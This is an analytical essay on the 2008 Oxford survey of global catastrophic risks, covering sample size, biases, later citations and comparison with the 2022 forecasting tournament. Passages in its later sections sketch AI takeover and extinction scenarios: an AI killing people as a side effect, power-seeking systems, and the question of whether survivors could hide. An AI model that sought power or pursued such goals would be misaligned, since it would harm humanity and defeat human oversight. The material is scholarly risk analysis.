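A later survey shows how hard it is to tell whether answers reflect firm views or habit. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, randomly assigned people to one of three differently worded questions about extremely bad outcomes from AI. According to its *FAQ*, all three versions had a median of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts uses the different versions to check that the result does not depend on the wording, and the agreement is reassuring on that point. But the medians would also agree if people with a vague sense of a small but serious danger tended to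 write 5% or 10% whatever the question.

The 2008 survey might have distinguished between the two explanations by asking how likely extinction would be if superintelligent AI had already killed a billion people. A respondent who agreed with Yudkowsky would have answered close to 100%, while one who had rounded two different guesses to 5% might have said 60% or 70%.

### Why the gap is not the chance of a warning shot

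The 5-point gap between the estimates for a million and a billion deaths leaves out every warning shot that people failed to act on in time. A warning shot is a harmful AI event that stops short of the worst outcome and could alert people before a larger disaster. The gap leaves these out because the AI question asked for the total number killed before 2100. If one superintelligent AI killed two million people in 2050 and another killed everyone in 2070, the whole sequence would count as extinction. For a person who answered 10% for a million deaths, 5% for a billion and 5% for extinction, the chance that a disaster of a million deaths comes first and extinction follows could be anything from 0% to 5%. If there is only one chance, as Yudkowsky claims, it would be 0%.

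The gap also includes disasters that would not serve as warnings. The survey counts deaths at any time before 2100, so a disaster in December 2099 counts as much as one in 2030. A disaster also counts if no larger one was on the way, or if its deaths were spread so thinly over several decades that few people noticed a pattern.

The survey's estimates leave out most events that might serve as a warning, because those events would kill fewer than a million people or involve weaker AI. In his lecture on nuclear war, Joseph Cirincione described a day in 1995 when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack. According to Reason, they opened the case holding the launch controls in front of President Boris Yeltsin and urged him to strike, but he held off because he believed the alarm was a mistake. Nobody died, yet the episode is still a standard warning about accidental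 nuclear war. An AI system that nearly caused a disaster, or killed a few hundred people, could have a similar effect, but it would fall within the 90% of futures in which superintelligent AI kills fewer than a million.

If Yudkowsky was right, only weaker systems could provide a warning, because a superintelligent AI that went wrong would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The survey excludes weaker systems, so it puts no upper or lower limit on the chance of a warning.

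A warning might also have no effect. Jonathan Wiener, who spoke at the conference, wrote in his abstract that rare and extreme catastrophes lack the visible early signals that usually move the public to demand action. John Oxford gave the example of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 50 million people. He wrote that small outbreaks in 1916 had given advance notice of the new infection and that people ignored them.

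## Who answered and how far the numbers can be trusted

Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people responded, what the respondents worked on, or how many people attended the conference. Bostrom later described the respondents as mainly academic experts on various global catastrophic risks. The only available count is 13, which Aird attributes to the online appendix of the 2020 paper by Beard, Rowe and Fox.

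The working paper that preceded it, Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), does not confirm the figure. The annotated list of published estimates at the end describes the 2008 survey as an informal poll of conference participants and doesn't state how many answered. The list does include response counts for two later surveys of AI researchers (170 of 550 people for the first and 352 for the second), so Rowe and Beard probably had no count for the Oxford survey when they compiled it.

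The figure of 13 respondents may come from counting the grey dots in Sandberg and Bostrom's plots. That would give the number of answers to one question, which could be lower than the number of people who returned the form. The online appendix is also not wholly reliable on this survey, since it apparently contains the mistaken claim that the predictions had no time frame. Thirteen is plausible for an informal questionnaire but unconfirmed.

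### How little thirteen answers settle

If 13 people answered, the median is the seventh-lowest answer. For example, their estimates of extinction by AI could have been 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, which gives a median of 5%, as in the survey. If two more participants had returned the form and both had written 1%, the median would have been 3%, and AI would have ranked below wars.

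The uncertainty can be calculated if the 13 people were a random sample of some larger group. Each answer would then be as likely to fall below the group's true median as above it, like a coin toss. The true median would lie outside the range from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest only if at most two answers fell below it or at most two fell above it, which has a probability of 184 in 8,192, or about 2%. In the invented example, that range is 0.5% to 20%. The narrower range from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest is 1% to 10%, and it would miss the true median about 9% of the time.

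The survey is too small to distinguish the 5% estimate for AI from the 4% for wars, or probably from the 2% for engineered pandemics. It might distinguish AI's 5% from the 0.05% for natural pandemics, a hundredfold difference. Rowe and Beard recommend reading most such estimates as a rough guide to risks that differ by orders of magnitude. They also distinguish three uses for a probability. Predicting a disaster, for instance to price insurance, needs an accurate number. Deciding which danger to work on needs only a ranking, and getting different groups to cooperate may need only a figure that everyone can accept for the time being. The survey could help groups cooperate and could provide a partial ranking.

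The coin-toss calculation also makes the survey's numbers look more reliable than they are, because the respondents were not a random sample but people who chose to come to the Oxford conference and then chose to fill in the form.

### Blank answers

Some of the blanks that Sandberg and Bostrom excluded may have meant zero. In the invented example, if four more people had left the AI question blank because they thought the disaster impossible, counting them as zeros would bring the total to 17 answers and lower the median from 5% to 2%.

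This error can only push the published medians up, and it probably affects AI and nanotechnology more than wars, because hardly anyone would skip the question about wars in the belief that the risk is zero. But a person who believes that the chance is zero can write 0, and a blank more naturally means "I don't know". A specialist in comets might reasonably decline to guess about AI, and leaving that person out of the median is better than insisting on a number. Rowe and Beard note that experts in more formal exercises can feel compelled to answer even when they are completely uncertain.

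An interviewer can find out what an expert's refusal means. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. The experts disputed whether this could ever happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards, only one still called it utterly impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time.

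Some of the Oxford blanks might likewise have become small positive numbers under questioning. Someone who moved from "impossible" to 0.1% would still have lowered the median, which depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it.

### Whether the respondents were unusually worried

People who don't take human extinction seriously are unlikely to spend four days at a conference on it, so those who came were probably more worried than other academics. Those who filled in the form may have been more worried still. Both effects would raise the estimates for every risk, including AI.

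One reply is that few participants had any stake in AI. Most of the speakers, at least, specialised in other subjects, and if they exaggerated any risk out of professional interest, it would probably have been one in their own field. Another reply is that people who have studied a danger may worry more because of what they have learned. A survey of people who had never thought about extinction would remove that expertise along with the bias.

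These replies weaken each other. If most respondents did not work on AI, they had no professional reason to exaggerate its risks, but they also knew little more about it than other educated people. If several did work on it, their answers were better informed but also more subject to the suspected bias. The Future of Humanity Institute ran the conference, and some of its own staff, or colleagues of Yudkowsky, may have filled in the form. With only 13 respondents, three or four who shared an outlook could have moved the median a long way.

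Experts can also deliberately understate risks. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war from past crises, left out some serious ones, apparently to avoid seeming alarmist. Manheim's disease experts refused to let him quote them because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations. The Oxford survey has an advantage here because Sandberg and Bostrom name no respondents, so nobody had to defend an estimate in public.

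### Practice and evidence

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the survey in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) but objected that its estimates were probably subjective and unreliable. Their reasons were that nobody had corrected for who chose to answer or trained the respondents beforehand to give probabilities that match how often things happen.

Training participants would have taken little time or money. Beard, Rowe and Fox report that a few hours with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and that in one experiment an hour of training in probability noticeably improved forecasts. The organisers could also have tested participants, as in Roger Cooke's "classical" method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. This method has been more accurate than simple averages in several studies.

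It is unclear whether training or testing respondents would have improved their estimates for 2100. The best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments lose much of their advantage on questions more than 12 months ahead, and the survey looked 92 years ahead. Rowe and Beard doubt that people who forecast accurately over a year would also do so over a century. Calibration training might have stopped some respondents from being overconfident, but they still wouldn't have known what a superintelligent AI would do.

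Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare the survey's median of 2% for extinction by an engineered pandemic, one of the few survey answers that can be set against a calculation, with simple models of the same kind of danger. In the figures that Rowe and Beard report, the annual chance of an existential catastrophe is at most 0.8 in a million from research on dangerous pathogens, 1.4 in a million from terrorism and 0.5 in a million from biological warfare. Together that is 2.7 in a million a year, or about 0.025% by 2100. The survey's median is about 80 times higher.

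The error could easily be in the models. The figure for research assumes that one in ten thousand of the resulting pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call a conservative guess, and Rowe and Beard say they were looking for a realistic lower bound. But biologists have real outbreaks, laboratory accidents and wars to work from. If a guess and a calculation can differ by a factor of 80 even with that evidence, the error for AI, where respondents had no such record, could be at least as large.

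### Whether the answers were independent

Averaging many guesses can produce a better one. The usual justification is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet about yes-or-no questions. If each member of a group is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and larger groups do better. For example, if 13 people each have a 55% chance of correctly judging whether the true chance of extinction by AI is above 1%, the majority will be right 64% of the time.

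The theorem also works in reverse. If each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right 36% of the time, and adding people makes it worse. Adding people helps only if they have some evidence that points, however weakly, towards the truth. The respondents had such evidence for asteroid impacts, but for superintelligent AI most of them had only arguments and one lecture.

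The answers may also not have been independent. Rowe and Beard point out that it is hard to make sure people filling in a survey at a conference are not influenced by others. The Oxford participants had listened to the same speakers and may have discussed the questions with each other. If their answers had a correlation of 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of 13 answers would be about as precise as the average of three independent ones.

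Shared reading could have had the same effect. By 2008 a few writers had published estimates, which Aird lists in his database. The philosopher John Leslie had put the chance of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more, and Bostrom had put the chance of an existential disaster at 25% or more. The astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. These are estimates of different things, but someone who remembered them would probably have thought 19% a natural answer for extinction and found 1% strangely low.

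An anonymous online survey would have helped a little, though Beard, Rowe and Fox doubt that it would be enough in communities this close-knit. They prefer methods that let experts influence one another and try to make that influence useful. In the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise. In a newer version, called IDEA, they discuss their disagreements openly and then each submit a final estimate anonymously. With both methods, some people will drift towards the majority for the sake of agreement, but the experts' reasons are recorded. Sandberg and Bostrom publish no reasons, so a reader who thinks 5% is too high or too low cannot examine the arguments behind it.

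### Vivid dangers and listed ones

Sandberg and Bostrom name the availability heuristic as one of two biases that may have affected the answers. This is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Four days of lectures on catastrophe would bring many examples to mind, which could have raised every estimate. The bias could also have lowered the estimates for AI, because people often neglect dangers that have never happened, though a vivid lecture may partly correct that neglect. Nobody can say which effect was larger.

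The other is unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a whole less likely than the sum of its parts when the parts are listed separately. A person asked about extinction in general might say 5%, but then give 2% each to AI, nanotechnology, war and disease when asked about them one at a time, for a total of 8%. A list also favours the risks it includes. Respondents had to think about superintelligent AI because it was listed, but they would think about a totalitarian world government only if it occurred to them.

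Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel describe ways to guard against both problems in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013). The survey asked for guesses based on general reflection, which they call "holistic" assessments. They compare this approach with more laborious methods on nine criteria, including effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields. In one method, the assessor first divides the danger into threats that cannot overlap. In another, the assessor imagines particular ways humanity might die out until few are left to add, then estimates what share of all possible futures they make up.

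Tonn and Stiefel suggest showing a panel of experts the results of every method before asking for a holistic judgement, and they do not say which method is best. Rowe and Beard object that this could mix up figures produced for different purposes, and their 2020 paper with Fox adds that it would blur useful differences between methods. The Oxford conference loosely resembled this proposal by accident, since some respondents heard a range of evidence before they guessed, but nobody put that evidence into comparable form for them.

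Beard, Rowe and Fox rate simple opinion surveys as medium for rigour, and low for both handling uncertainty and usefulness to policymakers. Still, 45% of the 66 sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion. In 2008 there was little better to compare the Oxford figures with.

### Whether the parts add up

The overall estimate of 19% allows a rough test for unpacking bias, which would make the estimates for separate causes add up to more than the overall one. The eight medians for extinction add up to 17.6%. If the causes are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 95% × 95% × 96% and so on through the list, or 83.6%, so the chance that at least one does is 16.4%. Both figures are slightly below 19%.

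Whether 17.6% or 16.4% is the better total depends on what the rows mean. If each row gives the chance that humanity actually dies out from that cause, the outcomes exclude one another, because extinction can happen only once. Adding the rows to get 17.6% is then correct, except that any disaster belonging in two rows is counted twice. If each row instead gives the chance that the cause would kill everyone if nothing else did so first, it is better to multiply the chances of surviving each cause, which gives a 16.4% risk of extinction.

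Overlap between the risks lowers both totals. Every nuclear war is also a war, so the 1% for nuclear wars should not be counted again, which leaves 16.6% by adding and 15.6% by multiplying. Nanotech weapons might also be used in wars. If deaths from those weapons accounted for the whole 4% for wars, the sum would fall to about 12.6%.

Depending on the overlap, about 1.4 to 6.4 percentage points of the 19% are left for unlisted risks, which include asteroids, climate change, physics experiments, unknowable threats and anything else respondents wrote in. The lower end looks small, given that several respondents named unknown dangers. If they believed those dangers were as serious as AI, the total should have been well above 19%, and unpacking bias could explain why it wasn't. The test therefore finds no sign of the bias but doesn't rule it out.

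The sum of the medians can also differ from the median total. Suppose three people each worry most about a different one of three causes, giving it 10% and the other two 1% each. Each person's total is 12%, but the median for each cause is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%. When people disagree about which danger is greatest, the sum of the medians tends to fall below the typical person's total. If the Oxford respondents disagreed in this way, their individual estimates for the separate causes may have added up to much more than 17.6%, and their estimates of the overall risk would then have been too low.

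Few people would guess 19%, the median answer for the total risk. If an odd number of people answered that question, as they would have if all 13 did, at least one person wrote exactly 19%, perhaps after adding up their own answers. If an even number answered, the median could be the midpoint between two rounder answers, such as 18% and 20% or 8% and 30%. Anyone who calculated the total by adding the rows would show no unpacking bias, however inflated the rows were.

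The medians do pass some simpler checks. For each risk, the estimated probability never rises as the death toll rises, and the estimate for nuclear wars never exceeds the estimate for all wars. Careless answers might have failed at least one of these checks, but passing them shows only that the medians are consistent in these respects.

### What has happened since 2008

Two of the survey's outcomes have almost certainly occurred. Respondents gave a 60% chance that a single natural pandemic would kill at least a million people. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic had led to about 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, including deaths from the disruption as well as the disease. If the virus had a natural origin, the pandemic met the survey's description. Respondents also gave a 98% chance that wars would kill at least a million people,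 and the wars in Syria, Ethiopia, Yemen, Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere have together almost certainly done so. The other causes have not come near a million deaths, and no cause has killed a billion people.

The respondents' 60% estimate for a pandemic that kills a million people may have been too low. If the risk is constant, 60% over 92 years implies a 16% chance of such a pandemic by 2026. Rowe and Beard cite a paper by Troy Day and colleagues that counts about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years, a rate that would mean between three and four by 2100. At that rate, 60% would be right if only one influenza pandemic in four killed a million people. The 1918 pandemic killed far more than that, and common estimates for those of 1957 and 1968 are a million or more each, so 60% looks low.

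The respondents' good judgement about wars and pandemics is weak evidence that they judged AI well, because AI of this kind did not exist. Wars and pandemics happen regularly, and a respondent could have reached a sensible answer by remembering the twentieth century. The two outcomes that have occurred were also the two that respondents rated most likely, so nearly any informed group would have done as well.

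The absence of an AI disaster is similarly weak evidence. If a respondent had spread a 10% chance of a million deaths evenly over the 92 years, then after 18 years without such a disaster, the chance for the remaining 74 would be about 8%. Someone who expected superintelligence only in the second half of the century, which is closer to Sandberg's view of a low risk that was likely to grow, would hardly have changed their estimate. People have good reasons to revise the 2008 figures for AI, but those reasons come from what has happened to the technology, not from the survey's other rows.

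### How the figures spread

In a footnote to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom cited the survey's 19% and added that the respondents' views did not necessarily represent those of the wider expert community. Few people who cited the survey later were as careful. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, also cited it in an article on extinction risk, although Aird records the organisation's own 2017 estimate for the next century as probably 3% or more.

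Some later estimates rely on the survey more than its results justify. *Global Challenges* (2015), a report on twelve threats to civilisation by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, put the chance that an unknown risk leads to extinction or a collapse without recovery within a century at 0.1%. According to Rowe and Beard, the only source for this was the Oxford survey. But the survey published no estimate for unknown risks, and even the gap between its overall figure and the sum of its figures for individual risks is 1.4 percentage points, fourteen times the report's estimate. The report also gave a range of 0% to 10% for AI, and Rowe and Beard list the survey among the sources for it, along with a blog post and its comments.

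The survey can also look like several pieces of evidence because other sources refer to it. *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites three sources for a figure its writer had given people, a chance of human extinction by 2100 of around 10%, or between 5% and 19%. The first is the Oxford survey, and the second is a 2018 Vox article by Liv Boeree that refers to the same survey. The third is Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. Stern chose that number to decide how much weight to give future generations, and Aird leaves it out of his database because it was never meant as an estimate.

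Aird started the database in 2020 partly to reduce this dependence on a single source. He warns that its entries are probably not very independent either, because many of the people who made them had seen each other's estimates or talked with each other at length. He had often come across the 2008 figures but had never seen most of the others that Beard, Rowe and Fox had collected, and he suspected that most of his readers had seen the survey too. He believed its estimates had contributed to his own change of career. He expected the same thing to happen, perhaps for another dozen years, with the figures the philosopher Toby Ord had just published in a book.

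## Later forecasts that also ask about several death tolls

Most estimates of the danger from AI since 2008 concern a single outcome, usually extinction or something close to it. Few researchers have asked about AI at several death tolls. The largest study to do so is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would cause human extinction by the same date. The median answers were 12% and 3% among AI experts, and 2.13% and 0.38% among superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate short-range forecasts in past tournaments.

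### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were superforecasters or experts on subjects related to the risks, including about 30 AI experts. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results in a post written with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she also reports answers about AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals may have been swapped.

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. They had to explain their reasoning in detail, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. No explanations were published for the Oxford answers.

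The institute also had to reward accuracy on questions that nobody can check for decades, or ever, so it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The idea is that careful people working from the same evidence should end up close to the truth, so someone who can predict their answers probably understands the evidence. But a person can also score well by knowing the opinions of a group that is wrong.

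*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that the specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two sides together. The specialists remained more pessimistic, above all about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

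### Putting the death tolls on one scale

The Oxford survey set its thresholds as numbers of deaths and the tournament as shares of the population, but the middle thresholds are close. Oxford's was a billion deaths, about 15% of the world's people in 2008. The tournament's was 10% of the population, or about 800 million people in 2022. By 2100 the world may have around 10 billion people, so 10% would be a billion. The Oxford median for AI fell by about a fifth with each tenfold rise in the toll, so moving from a billion deaths to 800 million would raise a 5% estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

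The Oxford survey's lowest threshold, a million deaths, was 0.015% of the world's population in 2008, far below the tournament's. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, falls well short of that threshold. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, though he considers Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death.

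The time limits differ more than the tolls. The Oxford question about AI was broader in this respect because it covered everyone AI killed before 2100, whereas the tournament required the deaths to fall within five years. If AI systems caused 20 million deaths a year for fifty years, the total would reach a billion, but no five-year period would come near 10% of humanity.

The 2022 tournament asked participants to estimate the risk from artificial intelligence of any kind, while the 2008 Oxford survey asked only about superintelligent AI. Deaths in a nuclear war set off by a military AI that was not superintelligent could therefore count in the tournament, but probably not in the survey. The tournament also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. This should make little difference to the estimates, since it would mean the death of more than 99.9999% of people.

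### How the answers compare

The last column of this table gives the ratio of two medians, so, as with the Oxford figures, it may not match any one person's view.

| Group | More than 10% of humanity, or a billion people | Extinction | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford participants, 2008 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

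The Oxford participants' 5% for a billion deaths is less than half the AI experts' figure for a similar toll and more than double the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction is higher than both groups'. The largest disagreement between 2008 and 2022 is about whether an AI disaster that killed about a billion people would leave survivors. The Oxford medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are equal, which implies that it would not, while both groups in the tournament thought it probably would.

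The superforecasters also gave figures for other causes, which can be compared with the 2008 figures to see whether the change since then is specific to AI. The institute's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might help someone make one, so participants estimated the two pandemic risks only in a separate survey after the tournament.

| Cause | A billion deaths, 2008 | More than 10% of humanity, 2022 | Extinction, 2008 | Extinction, 2022 |
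|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (superintelligent only in 2008) | 5% | 2.13% | 5% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemics | 10% | 0.8% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemics | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.0018% |

The AI and nuclear figures both fell from their 2008 levels by a factor of about two and a half at the lower threshold and about thirteen for extinction. In both sets of forecasts, nuclear weapons are about twice as likely as AI to cause the lesser disaster, and AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The match may partly be luck, since a few different answers in Oxford could have changed the 2008 medians. But it suggests that the superforecasters agreed with the Oxford participants about how AI compares with nuclear war, and thought extinction from either was much less likely.

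The pandemic figures fell further, and those for engineered pandemics fell most, by a factor of about 12 at the lower threshold and 200 at extinction. As in the Oxford medians, the share of catastrophes ending in extinction was highest for AI among these four causes, at 18%, compared with about 2% for nuclear weapons, 1% for engineered pandemics and 0.2% for natural ones.

The Oxford medians for separate causes of extinction add up to nearly all of the 19% overall estimate. In the tournament, the superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians need not add up to the total, but the superforecasters seem to have allowed more for dangers the questions didn't cover.

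They still took the risk from AI seriously despite giving it a low probability. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on prevention and put AI second, behind nuclear risk. They may have thought that nuclear weapons were the larger danger but that AI was more neglected.

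### Why forecasters expected survivors

The teams' written reasons help to explain the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. According to Hadshar, a common argument against extinction was that killing everyone would be difficult. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that isolated peoples who do not depend on the rest of civilisation number perhaps ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Other teams argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down such people, since they could neither switch it off nor compete with it. One compared them to raccoons, which it argued an AI would not bother to exterminate either.

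Some forecasters also expected people to fight back. An AI would need to take over mines, chip factories and robot production before it could operate without humans, and armies in several countries would have time to notice and attack.

These arguments count against the claim Yudkowsky made in Oxford that there would be nowhere to hide. The raccoon argument assumes that an AI kills people only when they are a threat or an obstacle, but the more pessimistic teams described ways everyone might die as a side effect. An AI trying to stop metal from corroding might remove oxygen from the air, and one trying to keep its computers cool might lower the planet's temperature. Living somewhere remote would not protect anyone from either. The pessimistic forecasters added that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of.

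So the chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction depends largely on why the AI is killing people, as well as on how capable it is. People will expect survivors in remote places if they imagine a war between an AI and the governments that want to shut it down, but not if they imagine an AI that remakes the planet for its own purposes.

Participants gave estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the differences between them support the view that capability matters too. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 1% of their median for catastrophe by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. For AI experts, the shares were 6%, 22% and 25%. Both groups seem to have thought that a disaster in the next few years would come from systems too weak to kill everyone, or from people misusing them, and that later systems would be more dangerous.

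### What could explain the difference from 2008

The Oxford survey excluded weaker AI systems, which raises its share of AI disasters ending in extinction, but this is probably not the main reason the share is lower in later forecasts. If it were, the share should have fallen more for AI than for nuclear war, because only the AI question changed its scope in this way. It fell by a factor of between five and six for both. A better explanation has to apply to every risk, which points to differences in who answered, how they answered or how much effort they made.

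The Oxford participants had chosen to spend several days discussing global catastrophic risks, whereas the superforecasters were selected for their record of predicting elections, wars and economic figures. The tournament's AI experts were more like the Oxford participants. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and is very concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Involvement in the movement may have raised the experts' estimates, though people can also join because they have studied the risks and found them serious.

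The superforecasters were also used to very small probabilities. Their median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. An Oxford participant who thought in steps of 1%, 5% and 10% could easily have written 5% for two different death tolls, but a superforecaster would have been much less likely to. The answer format can change people's estimates enormously. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their median answer was 5% in one version of the question and about one in 15 million in another. The versions differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds and in the examples they saw.

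The effect of effort is harder to separate from the other differences. The tournament's participants had months to think about how an AI might reach the last few thousand people, while the Oxford participants may have had minutes. But the tournament's experts also had months, and they put extinction at 3%, not far from the Oxford figure. More thought did not bring the groups' estimates together, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

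Those who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. The five AI experts in the top fifth put catastrophe at 3% and extinction at 0.24%, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth put them at 1.82% and 0.088%. Hadshar says the lower figures would deserve more weight if the scores also measure accuracy about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they do. One reason for doubt, she says, is that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

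The Oxford survey may have influenced the tournament. The tournament's background material on AI apparently listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. Most of the seven match entries in Aird's database, where one of the 5% figures is the Oxford median. If that median was on the list, the experts' 3% estimate is not fully independent of the survey, and some participants may have treated 5% or 10% as the highest respectable answer.

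### If advanced AI arrives

The Oxford medians combine the chance that advanced AI arrives with the chance that it then kills people. After the tournament, the institute partly separated these judgements by asking participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the tournament's 0.38% and 3% because fewer people answered this survey.

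A person who gave both of the superforecasters' medians could not have thought such AI more than 22.5% likely by 2070, because a higher chance multiplied by 1% would exceed the 0.225% total. The same calculation for the experts gives a ceiling of about 33%. The superforecasters' total was therefore low partly because they doubted that the technology would arrive by 2070, and partly because they thought it had only a 1% chance of killing everyone even if it did. Extending the period to 2200 raised their estimate to 3%, and the experts' to 7%.

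Artificial general intelligence in this sense is weaker than superintelligence, so these are not estimates of the risk the Oxford participants had in mind. But an Oxford participant who put extinction at 5% and was not certain that superintelligence would arrive must have put the risk of extinction if it did arrive above 5%, several times the superforecasters' 1%.

### How accurate the forecasters have been on AI

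Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| Outcome | Chance that AI or other domain experts gave it | Chance that superforecasters gave it |
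|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the experts' higher estimates of AI risk deserve more trust, because the experts also expected faster change in other areas, where they were wrong. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters said $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts were also further off about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They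 may have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid progress in general, and AI was the field where it happened.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to report medians, as Sandberg and Bostrom did.

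The institute also compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so this test gives no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The errors about progress still matter, because the risk depends partly on whether advanced AI arrives. Superforecasters who had expected the Olympiad result would presumably have thought advanced AI more likely by 2070. But even if they were certain it would arrive by then, their median for extinction would rise only to about 1%, a fifth of the Oxford figure. To reach 5%, they would have to change their minds about what such systems would do, and a benchmark score is little evidence of that. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the Oxford report, has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence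 exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Other forecasts with more than one level

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, also has questions about AI at two death tolls. Hadshar gives figures from around the time of the tournament: a 3.99% chance that a failure of AI reduces the population by more than 10% before 2100, and a 1.9% chance that it reduces it by more than 95%. The second is nearly half the first, a much higher share than either group in the tournament gave. But losing 95% of today's population would leave about 400 million people alive, so we can't tell from these figures whether Metaculus users agreed with the Oxford participants that a disaster on this scale would kill everyone.

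The questions also form a chain, in which users estimate the chance of any global catastrophe, then the chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, and then the chance that it would kill 95% of people. The 3.99% may be the product of two of these answers, since 21% times 19% is exactly 3.99%. If so, the warning from Beard, Rowe and Fox about multiplying a group's medians applies to it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also used a chain of probabilities, but he measured the first level of harm in money instead of deaths. For the period to 2070, he gave a 65% chance that people could build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, and a 65% chance that some would then seek power in ways that did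 great damage, for instance more than a trillion dollars' worth. Together these give about 14%. He put existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, at 5%, or a little over a third of that, so he thought harm on this scale would more likely than not stop short of an existential catastrophe.

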